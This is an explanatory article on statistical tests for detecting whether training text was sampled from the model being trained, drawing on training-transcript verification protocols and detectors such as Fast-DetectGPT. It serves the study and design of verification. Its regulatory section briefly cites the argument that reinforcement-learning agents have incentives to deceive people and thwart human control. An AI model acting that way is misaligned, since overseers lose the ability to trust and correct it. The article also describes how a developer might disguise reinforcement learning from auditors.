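# Likelihood tests for detecting that training samples were generated by the model being trained

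## What the test asks and the ideas behind it

A likelihood test for on-policy data is a statistical check on how a developer trained a language model. It uses a piece of training text and a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved shortly before training on that text, to assess whether the checkpoint generated the text. On-policy data is text sampled from the model in training, at or very near its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Text by people or other models is external data. The difference matters because reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, trains a model on its own outputs, while most other training uses text from elsewhere. The test addresses only the source of the text, not whether anyone scored it or rewarded the model for it.

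The idea combines research on how a developer can prove what went into a training run with research on how to recognise machine-generated text. The test is based on the probabilities that a language model assigns to words.

### Tokens, sampling, surprisal and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same model can give two different answers to the same prompt.

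The same computation also works on finished text. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model over an existing sentence and read off, at each position, the probability of the token that in fact came next. The product of these numbers is the probability that the model would have generated exactly this text *x* after the prompt *c*:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

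The product of several hundred probabilities is inconveniently small, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token that the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable tokens have higher surprisal.

Suppose that after "The cat slept on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2, "floor" 1/4, and "sofa" and "bed" 1/8 each. The surprisals are 0.69 nats for "mat", 1.39 for "floor", and 2.08 each for "sofa" and "bed". Entropy is the average surprisal when the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution. Here it is 1/2 × 0.69 + 1/4 × 1.39 + 1/4 × 2.08, or about 1.21 nats.

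If another writer chooses the word and uses the four options equally often, the average surprisal is 1.56 nats, which is above the entropy. If the writer always chooses "mat", the average is 0.69 nats, well below it. External text can therefore have an average surprisal above or below the entropy. Low surprisal alone is poor evidence that a model generated a text, because a famous speech that the model has memorised will also have very low surprisal. A model's own samples are distinguished by an average surprisal close to the entropy over a long enough stretch of text. The comparison means almost nothing for a single token, because surprisal varies widely from token to token even in the model's own samples.

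### Training on fixed text and on the model's own outputs

In the first stages of training, a model learns from a fixed set of documents or worked examples that the developer assembles beforehand. Each training step changes the weights so that the model assigns slightly higher probability to the tokens in this text. The content of the text does not depend on the state of the model.

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task, and the model generates several attempts, called rollouts. A scoring rule, such as a check on whether a program passes its tests, assigns each attempt a reward. The training step then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The updated model generates the next batch of attempts. In a strictly on-policy run, the checkpoint from just before the model trains on a batch is therefore the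 one that generated that batch.

Developers have a technical reason to keep to this arrangement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, considers a developer who has recorded Anthropic's model Claude doing a task and wants to train another model on the recordings. The recordings suit training stages that learn from fixed examples, but not on-policy reinforcement learning with GRPO or GSPO, two widely used algorithms that rely on importance ratios. An importance ratio is the probability of an attempt (or of one token in it) under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. If a different model made the attempt and the developer treats it as the trained model's own, the denominator is wrong, which makes the size of the correction wrong too.

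One training run often contains both external and on-policy data. The web agent in *What Broke & Why* first learns from examples to make valid tool calls, then from pairs of better and worse behaviour, and finally by reinforcement learning in a sandboxed browser. *ASIL* (2026) describes agents that operate software through structured data instead of screenshots. Their training starts with fixed traces, some of them checked outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and continues with on-policy reinforcement learning using an automatic evaluator. In such a run, a working test should classify the early segments as external data and the later ones as on-policy.

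### Why anyone would check

Several proposals for regulating AI would allow controllable tools but restrict systems that act on their own. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They reasoned that such agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is milder. It favours trustworthy AI tools and calls for highly autonomous systems to be independently reviewed before development begins if it is not obvious that they can be controlled.

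A rule of this sort needs something an inspector can look for. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates "Tool AI" from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and asks that definitions of prohibited development be as crisp as possible and that verification be practical. Autonomy is hard to define crisply, since the same model can answer questions in one product and run a browser in another. The training method is more concrete. Aguirre proposes liability, tiered regulation and limits on computing power, so a check on reinforcement learning would add to that plan.

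The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to providing the conditions for such a check. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a country would have to report all training code and data beforehand, and inspectors would confirm that the code used only approved techniques. A technical body could also ask for checkpoints. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, but researchers continue to build on it, as in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), which uses the treaty as its working case.

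If the approved list left out reinforcement learning, or allowed it only for certain purposes, inspectors under this treaty would already have access to everything the likelihood test needs. The test would add a check on the declared code, since a developer could show inspectors one program and run another.

Still, reinforcement learning is an imprecise proxy for agency. Developers also use it to improve answers to mathematics problems, and the first stage of *ASIL* trained agents on fixed traces without it. Detecting on-policy data gives a regulator evidence about the training method, but the regulator would need other grounds for calling the resulting system an agent.

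### Provers, verifiers and commitments

Research on checking training runs calls the developer the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the Prover hand over a training transcript (the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints) and the Verifier test whether it is true. They assume the Prover will lie only if the chance of getting caught is small. Their tests check whether the model trained on the declared data, whereas the likelihood test uses the same files to check where the data came from.

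A commitment prevents a dishonest Prover from altering files after learning which ones the Verifier wants to see. The Prover runs each file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the strings to the Verifier. Changing a single letter of a file produces a different string, and finding a second file with the same string is infeasible. In the scheme of *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the Verifier holds hashes of the training data and of periodic snapshots of the weights without seeing the contents. The later checks run on a cluster that cannot communicate with the outside world, so the Prover's secrets stay private.

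A commitment fixes a file's contents but doesn't guarantee that they are true. A Prover who records false data from the start will still have valid hashes for it. Suppose the Prover trains on the model's own rollouts but commits to paraphrases of them written by another model. The likelihood test would correctly identify the committed data as external, and only checking that data against the checkpoints could expose the false record. A Prover who really did train on the paraphrases would be reporting honestly, but would no longer have the self-generated data that on-policy algorithms depend on.

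### Two kinds of error

The Verifier raises a false alarm when it judges external data to be on-policy, and it misses when it judges on-policy data to be external. Under a rule that restricts reinforcement learning, a false alarm puts an honest developer under suspicion and a miss lets a violation go undetected. For any given score, moving the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

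The false-alarm rate matters because training involves so much data. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. Its developers audited the training every one to three days, and each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, or types of practice task. A Verifier who tested 100,000 external samples with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would label about 1,000 of them on-policy. A few flagged samples in a large run therefore do not prove that any of the data was on-policy. If the Verifier flagged 60 per cent of a segment, chance could not explain the result, but a shared cause might. For example, a segment full of boilerplate legal text could mislead the test in the same way thousands of times.

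### The likelihood ratio

Suppose for now that all external text comes from one source, under which each text x has a known probability q(x). The Verifier computes the likelihood ratio p(x | c) / q(x), using the same prompt for both probabilities. This ratio is how many times more probable the text is under the checkpoint than under the outside source. If it exceeds a threshold, the Verifier declares the text on-policy.

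In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the likelihood-ratio test has the lowest miss rate. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A test amounts to a list of the texts that the Verifier will call on-policy. Adding a text x to the list raises the false-alarm rate by q(x) and lowers the miss rate by p(x | c). With a fixed limit on false alarms, the Verifier therefore lowers the miss rate most by adding the texts with the highest ratio of p to q first and stopping when it reaches the limit.

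The cat example shows how quickly evidence can build up. Suppose the outside source is the writer who uses the four words equally often, so that q is 1/4 for each. The ratio is then 2 for "mat", 1 for "floor" and 1/2 for "sofa" or "bed". Suppose also that every position in a text offers this same choice. Eight typical tokens from the checkpoint would be four "mat", two "floor", one "sofa" and one "bed", and their ratios multiply to 4, which is weak evidence. Eighty typical tokens from the checkpoint give 4 to the tenth power, or roughly a million to one, while eighty from the outside writer give roughly one to a million.

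Real cases are harder because q is unknown. The Verifier can compute p exactly, given the checkpoint, the prompt and the sampling settings, but external text might come from a novelist, a programmer, another company's model or an earlier version of the same model. Each has a different q, and the best test against one may be poor against another. The ratio changes more slowly when the outside source is closer to the checkpoint, and if the two distributions are identical, no amount of text will separate them.

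Practical tests can replace q with a second language model, which serves as a rough outside source, or drop q and use only the checkpoint's own probabilities. The standardised score takes the second approach and measures how far a sample's total surprisal lies from its total entropy. The lemma does not guarantee that either approach gives the best possible test, so their error rates have to be measured in experiments.

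### The test step by step

1. During training, the Prover saves the data in order, with the prompts and sampling settings, along with regular checkpoints. The Prover computes a hash of each file and sends the hashes to the Verifier.
2. After receiving the hashes, the Verifier picks segments of the run at random, and samples within them.
3. The Prover makes available the chosen samples, their prompts and the last checkpoint before each segment. The Verifier recomputes the hashes and rejects any file that does not match.
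4. The Verifier runs the checkpoint over each prompt and sample without generating anything new, and records two things at every position: the surprisal of the token that is there, and the entropy of the model's distribution.
5. The Verifier discards the positions that no model would have written even in a genuine rollout. In an agent's session these include the task description and the results that tools returned.
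6. From the remaining positions the Verifier computes a score, either a likelihood ratio against a stand-in for the outside source or a comparison of surprisal with entropy.
7. The Verifier compares the score with a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier trials on text of the same kind that is certainly external, and its level fixes the false-alarm rate.
8. The Verifier reports a verdict for each sample and, for each segment, the share of samples that look on-policy, to set against the share that false alarms alone would produce.

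The fourth step takes little compute compared with training, because the model processes the text only once and no weights change. The fifth step is easy to overlook. When an agent reads web pages during a long session, most of the session's text may be other people's words. A score over the whole session would then indicate external data, even though the model chose every action.

An "on-policy" verdict doesn't show how the developer used the text after the model generated it. The developer may have scored a thousand attempts and used the rewards to adjust the weights, or may have asked the model to restate some technical manuals and trained it on the results without scoring them. The checkpoint assigns the same probabilities to a given text in both cases. Evidence of rewards is in the training code and logs. The audit records in *Avalon-M1*, for example, store rewards with the tool results.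 A Verifier who needs to establish that reinforcement learning took place would also have to ask for such records.

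## Training transcripts: checking committed data against saved checkpoints

Researchers first proposed keeping records of training runs to settle who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that wants to prove it owns a stolen model, and a model owner who pays strangers to do part of the training and wants to check that they did the work. In the scheme, the Prover logs the starting weights, the examples used in each step and the weights at regular intervals. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one on the logged examples and checks that the result is close to the later one. A thief who has only the final weights and the dataset would have to work backwards to plausible starting weights, which Jia and colleagues calculated takes at least as much computation as training. *Open Problems in Technical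 AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers later found ways to fake such proofs with little computation.

A regulator has a harder problem, because the party under inspection did train the model, has the true log, and may be willing to spend more on faking a log than the original run cost. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* addresses this version of the problem. In its scheme, AI chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the Prover has to account for each copy with a transcript. Shavit lists the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning among the facts a Verifier could then learn. Shavit counts this fraction as one of the run's settings, so the Verifier would learn it from the Prover's declaration and would rely on the other checks to show that the declaration was true.

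### The protocol of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes a protocol that first prevents the Prover from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. Before training, the Prover hashes every data point, then hashes the results together with a short random number. The final hash seeds a public random-number generator that sets the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order. This setup prevents a known attack in which the Prover writes documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. The Prover must tailor such documents to the weights at the moment of training, but cannot know those weights when choosing the data. The Prover holds out the last documents in the shuffled order as a validation set, which the Verifier uses for comparison.

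After the run, the Verifier works through the transcript:

1. The Verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under inspection, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights and data order against it.
2. For each segment, meaning the data between two neighbouring checkpoints, the Verifier draws about 1 per cent of the data points. The Verifier computes the model's loss on each of them, which for a language model is the average surprisal per token, at the checkpoint before the segment and at the one after it.
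3. Using similar losses for validation data and for random data from the whole run, the Verifier checks that the model learned from this segment when the Prover said it did, and estimates how much of the segment the Prover may have skipped.
4. The Verifier looks for sudden jumps in the validation loss and in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints.
5. The Verifier retrains every suspicious segment, plus a few random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the Prover's.

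Retraining never reproduces the weights exactly, because of small numerical differences between runs. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the distance between the retrained weights Ŵᵢ and the reported weights Wᵢ by the average distance that the two moved from the earlier checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

An error above a set tolerance counts against the Prover. The loss comparisons take much less compute than retraining. They require four sets of losses, each on 1 per cent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so the total is about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the run.

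### Measuring memorisation

A model predicts text a little better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the effect for a data point *d* and weights *W* as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

and define the memorisation delta as the change over one segment, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁). Suppose the loss on a document falls from 3.30 to 3.20 nats per token while the validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18. M rises from −0.10 to −0.02, so the delta is 0.08. The subtraction removes the part of the improvement that came from the model getting better at text in general.

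To check the data order, the Verifier counts how many of a segment's points have a delta above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half the points would be above the median, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would happen by chance about once in 500 trials.

A related calculation limits how much data the Prover could have skipped. The Verifier finds the range of deltas that contains the lowest 10 per cent of validation points, then measures what share of the segment's points fall in that range. Points that the model never trained on should behave like validation points, so about 10 per cent of any skipped points should fall there too. If 2 per cent of the segment's points do, the Prover can have skipped at most about a fifth (2/10) of the segment.

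For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Training took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. On average, memorisation of a segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate (the size of each step) is small.

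They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

| What the Prover does | What exposed it in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs and reports them as one | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging real ones | No memorisation peak at the invented checkpoints, even with 1 per cent of the data |
| Trains on undeclared extra data | A spike in weight change, then retraining; the memorisation test found nothing |
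| Skips some of the declared data | The estimate of skipped data, which was close to zero for honest runs of every model except the smallest Pythia |

The extra data in the GPT-2 experiments amounted to 50 per cent of a segment when it was more web text and 5 per cent when it was computer code. The simulated skipping ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics and say the methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

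These results come from ordinary training on fixed text. The memorisation tests may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the update makes low-scoring attempts less probable. The loss on those attempts should rise after training, so their memorisation delta would tend to be negative even when the Prover declared everything truthfully. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz also argue in *Behavioral Canaries* that memorisation-based audits are ineffective for models trained by reinforcement learning, because it mainly changes a model's style of behaviour. A likelihood test for on-policy data avoids this problem by using only the checkpoint from before the update.

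### Why correct retraining does not reveal the source

When a segment retrains correctly, the Verifier learns that the declared data and settings turn one checkpoint into the next. The calculation uses the weights, the text and the loss function, but not the text's origin. If a person typed exactly the words that the model generated, training on either copy would give the same result.

A dishonest Prover could exploit this. In a strictly on-policy step the importance ratio is 1, and the basic update for an attempt x at a prompt c is proportional to

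A × ∇ log p(x | c)

where ∇ log p(x | c) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of the text fastest, and A measures how much better the attempt scored than the others. Fine-tuning on a worked example uses the same expression with A equal to 1. The Prover could run reinforcement learning, declare it as fine-tuning on purchased examples that carry different weights, and pass the retraining check. Negative values of A would look odd in a fine-tuning run, but a Prover who threw away the low-scoring attempts would have none to explain.

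Stronger proofs of computation, even perfect ones, also don't show who wrote the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic systems that prove that each update ran on the committed data and weights. Newer protocols also tend to start from a dataset that exists before training. In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner publishes the dataset as part of the task, and a committee later replays randomly chosen intervals. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for the first stage of training, in which the developer commits to the dataset beforehand. It leaves reinforcement learning as an open problem.

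Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. They offer a version for a developer who receives data in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. That would fix the order of a batch of rollouts, but the Prover already knows the current weights when the rollouts appear and could choose text to steer the weights. A likelihood test would make this harder, because such text would probably look unlike the model's normal output. But it would not stop a Prover who generated a huge number of genuine rollouts and kept only the ones that moved the weights in the desired direction.

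### From a loss comparison to an on-policy test

The second step of the protocol already gives the Verifier the loss on each sampled data point at the checkpoint before its segment. Multiplied by the number of tokens, this is the total surprisal in the standardised score. The Verifier also has the data, the checkpoints and the means to run one on the other. The additions are fairly small:

- **Token-level probabilities.** An average loss is not enough, because the standardised score also needs the entropy and expected variance at each position. The Verifier can record these in the pass that computes the loss.
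- **Prompts and formatting.** The Verifier has to give the model the same context that it had when the text was written, including hidden instructions and the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A missing prompt can make genuine output look surprising.
- **The mask.** This is the list of positions that counted towards the training loss. The Verifier needs it to discard text that the model did not write.
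- **Sampling settings.** A developer can make the model choose likely words more often than its raw probabilities imply, and the score has to allow for this.
- **External text for comparison.** The validation set cannot always serve here. If the Prover secretly trained on rollouts, the held-out data will be rollouts too. The Verifier has to bring text of the same kind from a known source.

Retraining helps check two of these, the prompt and the mask. The update depends on both, so a false version of either will usually lead to different weights. A Prover who relabelled the model's own tokens as tool output, to hide them from the likelihood test, would risk failing the retraining check. Small changes might still fall within the check's tolerance.

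Some evidence suggests that the loss before training would separate the two kinds of data. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of chat models as they processed different texts. On the models' own replies, the median was near zero and almost every token was below 1 nat. Entropy was much higher on ordinary web pages, and the two distributions hardly overlapped. A model's surprisal on its own samples stays close to its entropy, so these replies should have a very low loss before the model trains on them. Compared with web text, they would look already memorised. Text that the model has in fact memorised also has low entropy, so low loss alone could cause false alarms. The low entropy also depended strongly on the text being in the part of the chat format reserved for the model's replies, which gives the Verifier a practical reason to insist on the original formatting.

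### How far apart the checkpoints can be

The test treats the last saved checkpoint as the model that generated every sample in the following segment. This is exactly true only for samples generated before the next update. As further updates change the weights, the checkpoint becomes a worse approximation of the version that generated the text.

Write p for the checkpoint's distribution and w for that of the weights that generated the sample. Let δ be the average surprisal that the checkpoint assigns to text from w, minus the checkpoint's entropy, per token. If w and p are the same, δ is zero. If σ is the standard deviation of surprisal per token, drift moves the average standardised score of a sample of n tokens by about

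√n × δ / σ

Longer samples make the Verifier's task harder, because random variation in the average surprisal shrinks with length but the drift does not. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that the average surprisal converges to its expected value even though the tokens of real text depend on each other. It also gives a test for whether a text came from a known model or from a distinguishable other source, and shows that both error rates fall exponentially with length. This is a problem for checking transcripts, because a slightly older copy of the model also becomes distinguishable when the text is long enough.

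Even a small drift can make the test reject genuine rollouts. In the earlier cat example, suppose a few updates raise the probability of "mat" from 1/2 to 0.55 and lower the others in proportion. Under the old checkpoint, the average surprisal of the new model's text falls from 1.21 to 1.16 nats, so δ is −0.052, and σ is 0.57. Samples of 1,000 such tokens would have an average standardised score of about −2.9 instead of zero. A Verifier who accepted scores between −3 and 3 would reject more than two in five genuine rollouts.

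A likelihood ratio against an outside source works much better under the same drift. If the outside writer uses the four words equally often, 1,000 tokens from the checkpoint give an average log ratio of about 173 nats in favour of the checkpoint. Text from the drifted model gives about 225 nats, because that model uses the checkpoint's most common word even more often. Drift towards more varied text would lower the ratio. The standardised score therefore needs more closely spaced checkpoints than a ratio against a clearly different source.

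The checkpoint spacing also depends on how fast the model changes. Suppose δ changes by 0.001 nats per training step and σ is 0.6. A Verifier who can tolerate a shift of one standard deviation could use checkpoints about 60 steps apart for samples of 100 tokens, 19 steps apart for 1,000 tokens and 6 steps apart for 10,000. Judging many samples together does not solve the problem, because the drift shifts them all in the same direction.

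Choi and colleagues' interval of 1,000 steps could be longer than an entire reinforcement learning run. The runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) lasted 100 steps, or two rounds of 100. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the rate used for fine-tuning in the same work, which suggests slow drift but doesn't determine its size. Some developers may save no checkpoints between the start and end of a run. The reinforcement learning tools of Fireworks AI, which provides model training as a service, don't by default save periodic full checkpoints from which a run could resume.

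The Verifier can estimate the drift over a whole segment directly by having the checkpoint at the end of the segment generate answers to the segment's own prompts, then scoring those answers under the checkpoint at the start. If the drift is too large, there are several ways to work around it.

The option that takes the fewest resources is to choose samples from the first few steps after a checkpoint. Some training systems generate rollouts one step ahead to save time, as in *ProofVerifier* (2026). The first batch may then come from weights one step older than the checkpoint, but this should matter little. A bigger worry is that a Prover who knows the checkpoint schedule could put harmless external data in those steps. Shavit proposed taking snapshots at random times to stop a Prover from swapping in false weights just before a scheduled snapshot, and this would help here too.

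A Verifier who is already retraining a segment approximately reproduces the weights at each step between checkpoints, and can score each batch just before training on it. This requires the Prover to save the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights. If the Verifier lacks suitable hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover retrain a chosen segment and hand over more closely spaced checkpoints. The Prover can also save more checkpoints during the original run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes, so saving every step of a 100-step run would need 81 terabytes, which they regard as modest for a large computing cluster.

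Drift could even be useful evidence. In a genuine on-policy run, scores should start near zero after each checkpoint, move gradually away, and return to zero at the next one. External data would be unlikely to follow this pattern. Nobody seems to have looked for it in a real run.

### Who has proposed the test

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have proposed or tried scoring committed training samples under the preceding checkpoint to find out whether the model wrote them. The evidence for the test is therefore indirect and comes from work on related problems.

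The closest proposal is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that data cannot be put in a random order when the model generates them during training, and suggests checking instead that the data did not arise in a way that would help an attacker. Its options include having the Prover hand over the program that generated synthetic data, and measuring how well an already trained model predicts the data. This measurement resembles the likelihood test, but it is meant to show whether the data look like the text the trained model learned from. The paper does not suggest using the run's own checkpoints to identify what generated the data.

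Radvand and colleagues supply the statistical test, which they illustrate with schools, publishers and companies that want to know which model wrote a document. A Verifier could use the test on a transcript with few changes beyond the allowance for drift.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) combines likelihoods with training transcripts to detect model theft. A developer who has the ordered transcript of a training run, and suspects that somebody else's model derives from that run, checks how well the suspect model predicts text from the transcript. In one experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, this worked even when the suspect model returned only text and the researchers had to estimate its probabilities from up to 16 samples per passage. The result concerns what a model learned from, so it doesn't establish who wrote the training text.

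In distributed reinforcement learning, project operators check which weights produced a rollout. The system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) has contributors send a small fingerprint of the model's internal state for each token, so that they cannot pass off an outdated model's output as current. Contributors have a reason to supply the fingerprint because they want their text to count as on-policy, whereas a developer hiding reinforcement learning would not want that and would have a reason to withhold it.

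Monitoring the hardware could reduce the need for the statistical test. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a data centre whose records identify every pass through a model, the chip that ran it and the time. A Verifier could search these records for the computation that generated a suspicious sample, instead of inferring the sample's source from its wording.

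## Fast-DetectGPT: a score built from the model's own probabilities

Nobody seems to have tried the likelihood test on a committed transcript, so the closest evidence comes from programs that detect machine-generated text. The most relevant is Fast-DetectGPT (2023), whose score is the standardised score with the sign reversed. It separated human from machine text very well in its own tests, but some of that success probably came from how the researchers generated the machine passages.

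### GLTR and DetectGPT

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early detector, helps readers spot generated text by colouring each word according to its rank in a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Human text contains more red and purple than generated text. In a study with 35 students, the colours raised the share of texts they judged correctly from 54 to 72 per cent. The tool relies on the assumption that text generators choose mostly from the most likely words. This was true of the GPT-2 samples in the tests, which were generated with settings that favoured likely words or allowed only the top 40.

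*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. It hides about 15 per cent of the words, uses a second model to fill the gaps, and repeats this 100 times. The changes usually make machine text less probable under the model that wrote it, but can make human text either more or less probable.

Studies of detectors usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DetectGPT averaged 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia passages and 0.97 on stories across five models, but it was slow because the model had to process every altered version of a text separately.

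### How Fast-DetectGPT works

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered passages with alternative tokens. At each position they leave the earlier text as it is and consider what else the model could have written next. One pass over the passage gives the probabilities of all these alternatives. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model over the passage and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
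2. At each position, draw 10,000 alternative tokens from the model's distribution, always using the original text as context.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of each set of alternatives, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 10,000 totals.
4. Compute the score d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ.
5. Judge the passage machine-generated if d is above a chosen threshold.

A program can also compute μ and σ exactly, without random draws, by summing over the model's whole list of tokens. Bao and colleagues found this about 10 per cent faster and almost equally accurate. The exact μ is the negative of the total entropy, and log p(x) is the negative of the total surprisal. A high d therefore means that the text is less surprising than expected under the model, which is the opposite of what a high standardised score means.

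In the tests on five open models, average log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50, but Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them, reached 0.99. Some words, such as the name of a new character in a story, are hard to predict no matter who wrote the text. Subtracting the entropy stops a passage from looking suspicious merely because it has many or few such words.

### Accuracy with and without the generating model

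For the main experiments, Bao and colleagues took 500 human-written passages each from XSum (news), SQuAD (Wikipedia) and WritingPrompts (stories). They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a passage and had it write the rest. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. In tests that treated the generating model as unknown, GPT-J supplied the alternative tokens and GPT-Neo the probabilities. The tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 used 150 passages per collection and replaced the Wikipedia passages with answers to biomedical questions.

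| Source of the machine text | Model used for scoring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models | The generating model | 0.989 |
| Five open models | Stand-ins | 0.968 |
| ChatGPT | Stand-ins | 0.962 |
| GPT-4 | Stand-ins | 0.906 |

Scoring with the generating model did not always give such high accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Llama 2, the AUROC on Wikipedia passages was only about 0.87.

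AUROC also doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87 per cent of ChatGPT's stories while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the human-written ones. It caught 89 per cent of GPT-4's stories, but wrongly flagged up to 10 per cent of the human-written ones.

The gain in speed was clearer. On the same chip, DetectGPT took about 22 hours to score the news passages, while Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes.

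### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Later detectors have improved on these results only modestly. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned function to each token's log-probability before combining the results. The researchers tested it on the same kinds of passage, but gave the models 120 tokens of human text and had them write up to 200 more. When the generating model did the scoring, Fast-DetectGPT had average AUROCs of 0.80 on news, 0.86 on Wikipedia passages and 0.89 on stories, while AdaDetectGPT had 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92. When stand-in models scored text from GPT-4o, the two detectors had almost equal AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.957.

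Classifiers trained on labelled examples can do better on familiar material. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) trained one on output from a mixture of 37 sampling settings, and it was at least 95 per cent accurate on each. Average accuracy fell to 72 per cent when they took the human news articles from a different source. RepreGuard, another recent approach, uses a stand-in model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities, and its performance is stable on unfamiliar kinds of text, according to *WaveDetect* (2026). *FIBER* (2026), a detector from November, still uses Fast-DetectGPT's score as its main evidence about the text as a whole.

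Most of these detectors are designed to flag text from any AI system, which is what a teacher checking an essay wants, but a Verifier has to treat another company's model as an external source. Such a detector would raise false alarms whenever a developer honestly trained on purchased AI output.

### Deriving the standardised score

For the token at position t, let Sₜ be its surprisal, Hₜ the entropy of the model's distribution at that position, and Vₜ the variance of surprisal under the same distribution. The standardised score is

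z = Σₜ (Sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ Vₜ)

Suppose the checkpoint wrote the text at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities during sampling, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Given the earlier tokens, the next token is then a random draw from the same distribution used to compute Hₜ. The expected value of Sₜ is therefore Hₜ, and the expected difference is zero. This holds at every position, whatever came before, so the expected value of the whole sum is zero.

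The variance of the sum follows from the same fact. When the model draws token t, the earlier differences are fixed, and the new difference averages zero whatever they were. It is therefore uncorrelated with them, so the variances add. The variance of the sum is the average of ΣVₜ, and dividing the sum by √(ΣVₜ) gives a score with variance close to 1. The variance is not exactly 1, and the mean of the score is not exactly zero, because ΣVₜ varies somewhat from text to text.

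No step requires the tokens to be independent. Such a sum is a martingale, like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game. Zhou and colleagues use a central limit theorem for martingales to show that the score's distribution approaches a standard normal (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) as the text gets longer. Their tests on three datasets and two models supported the approximation. The result requires the observed and expected probabilities to come from the same model. If a second model supplies the alternative tokens, as in the stand-in version of Fast-DetectGPT, the mean is generally no longer zero.

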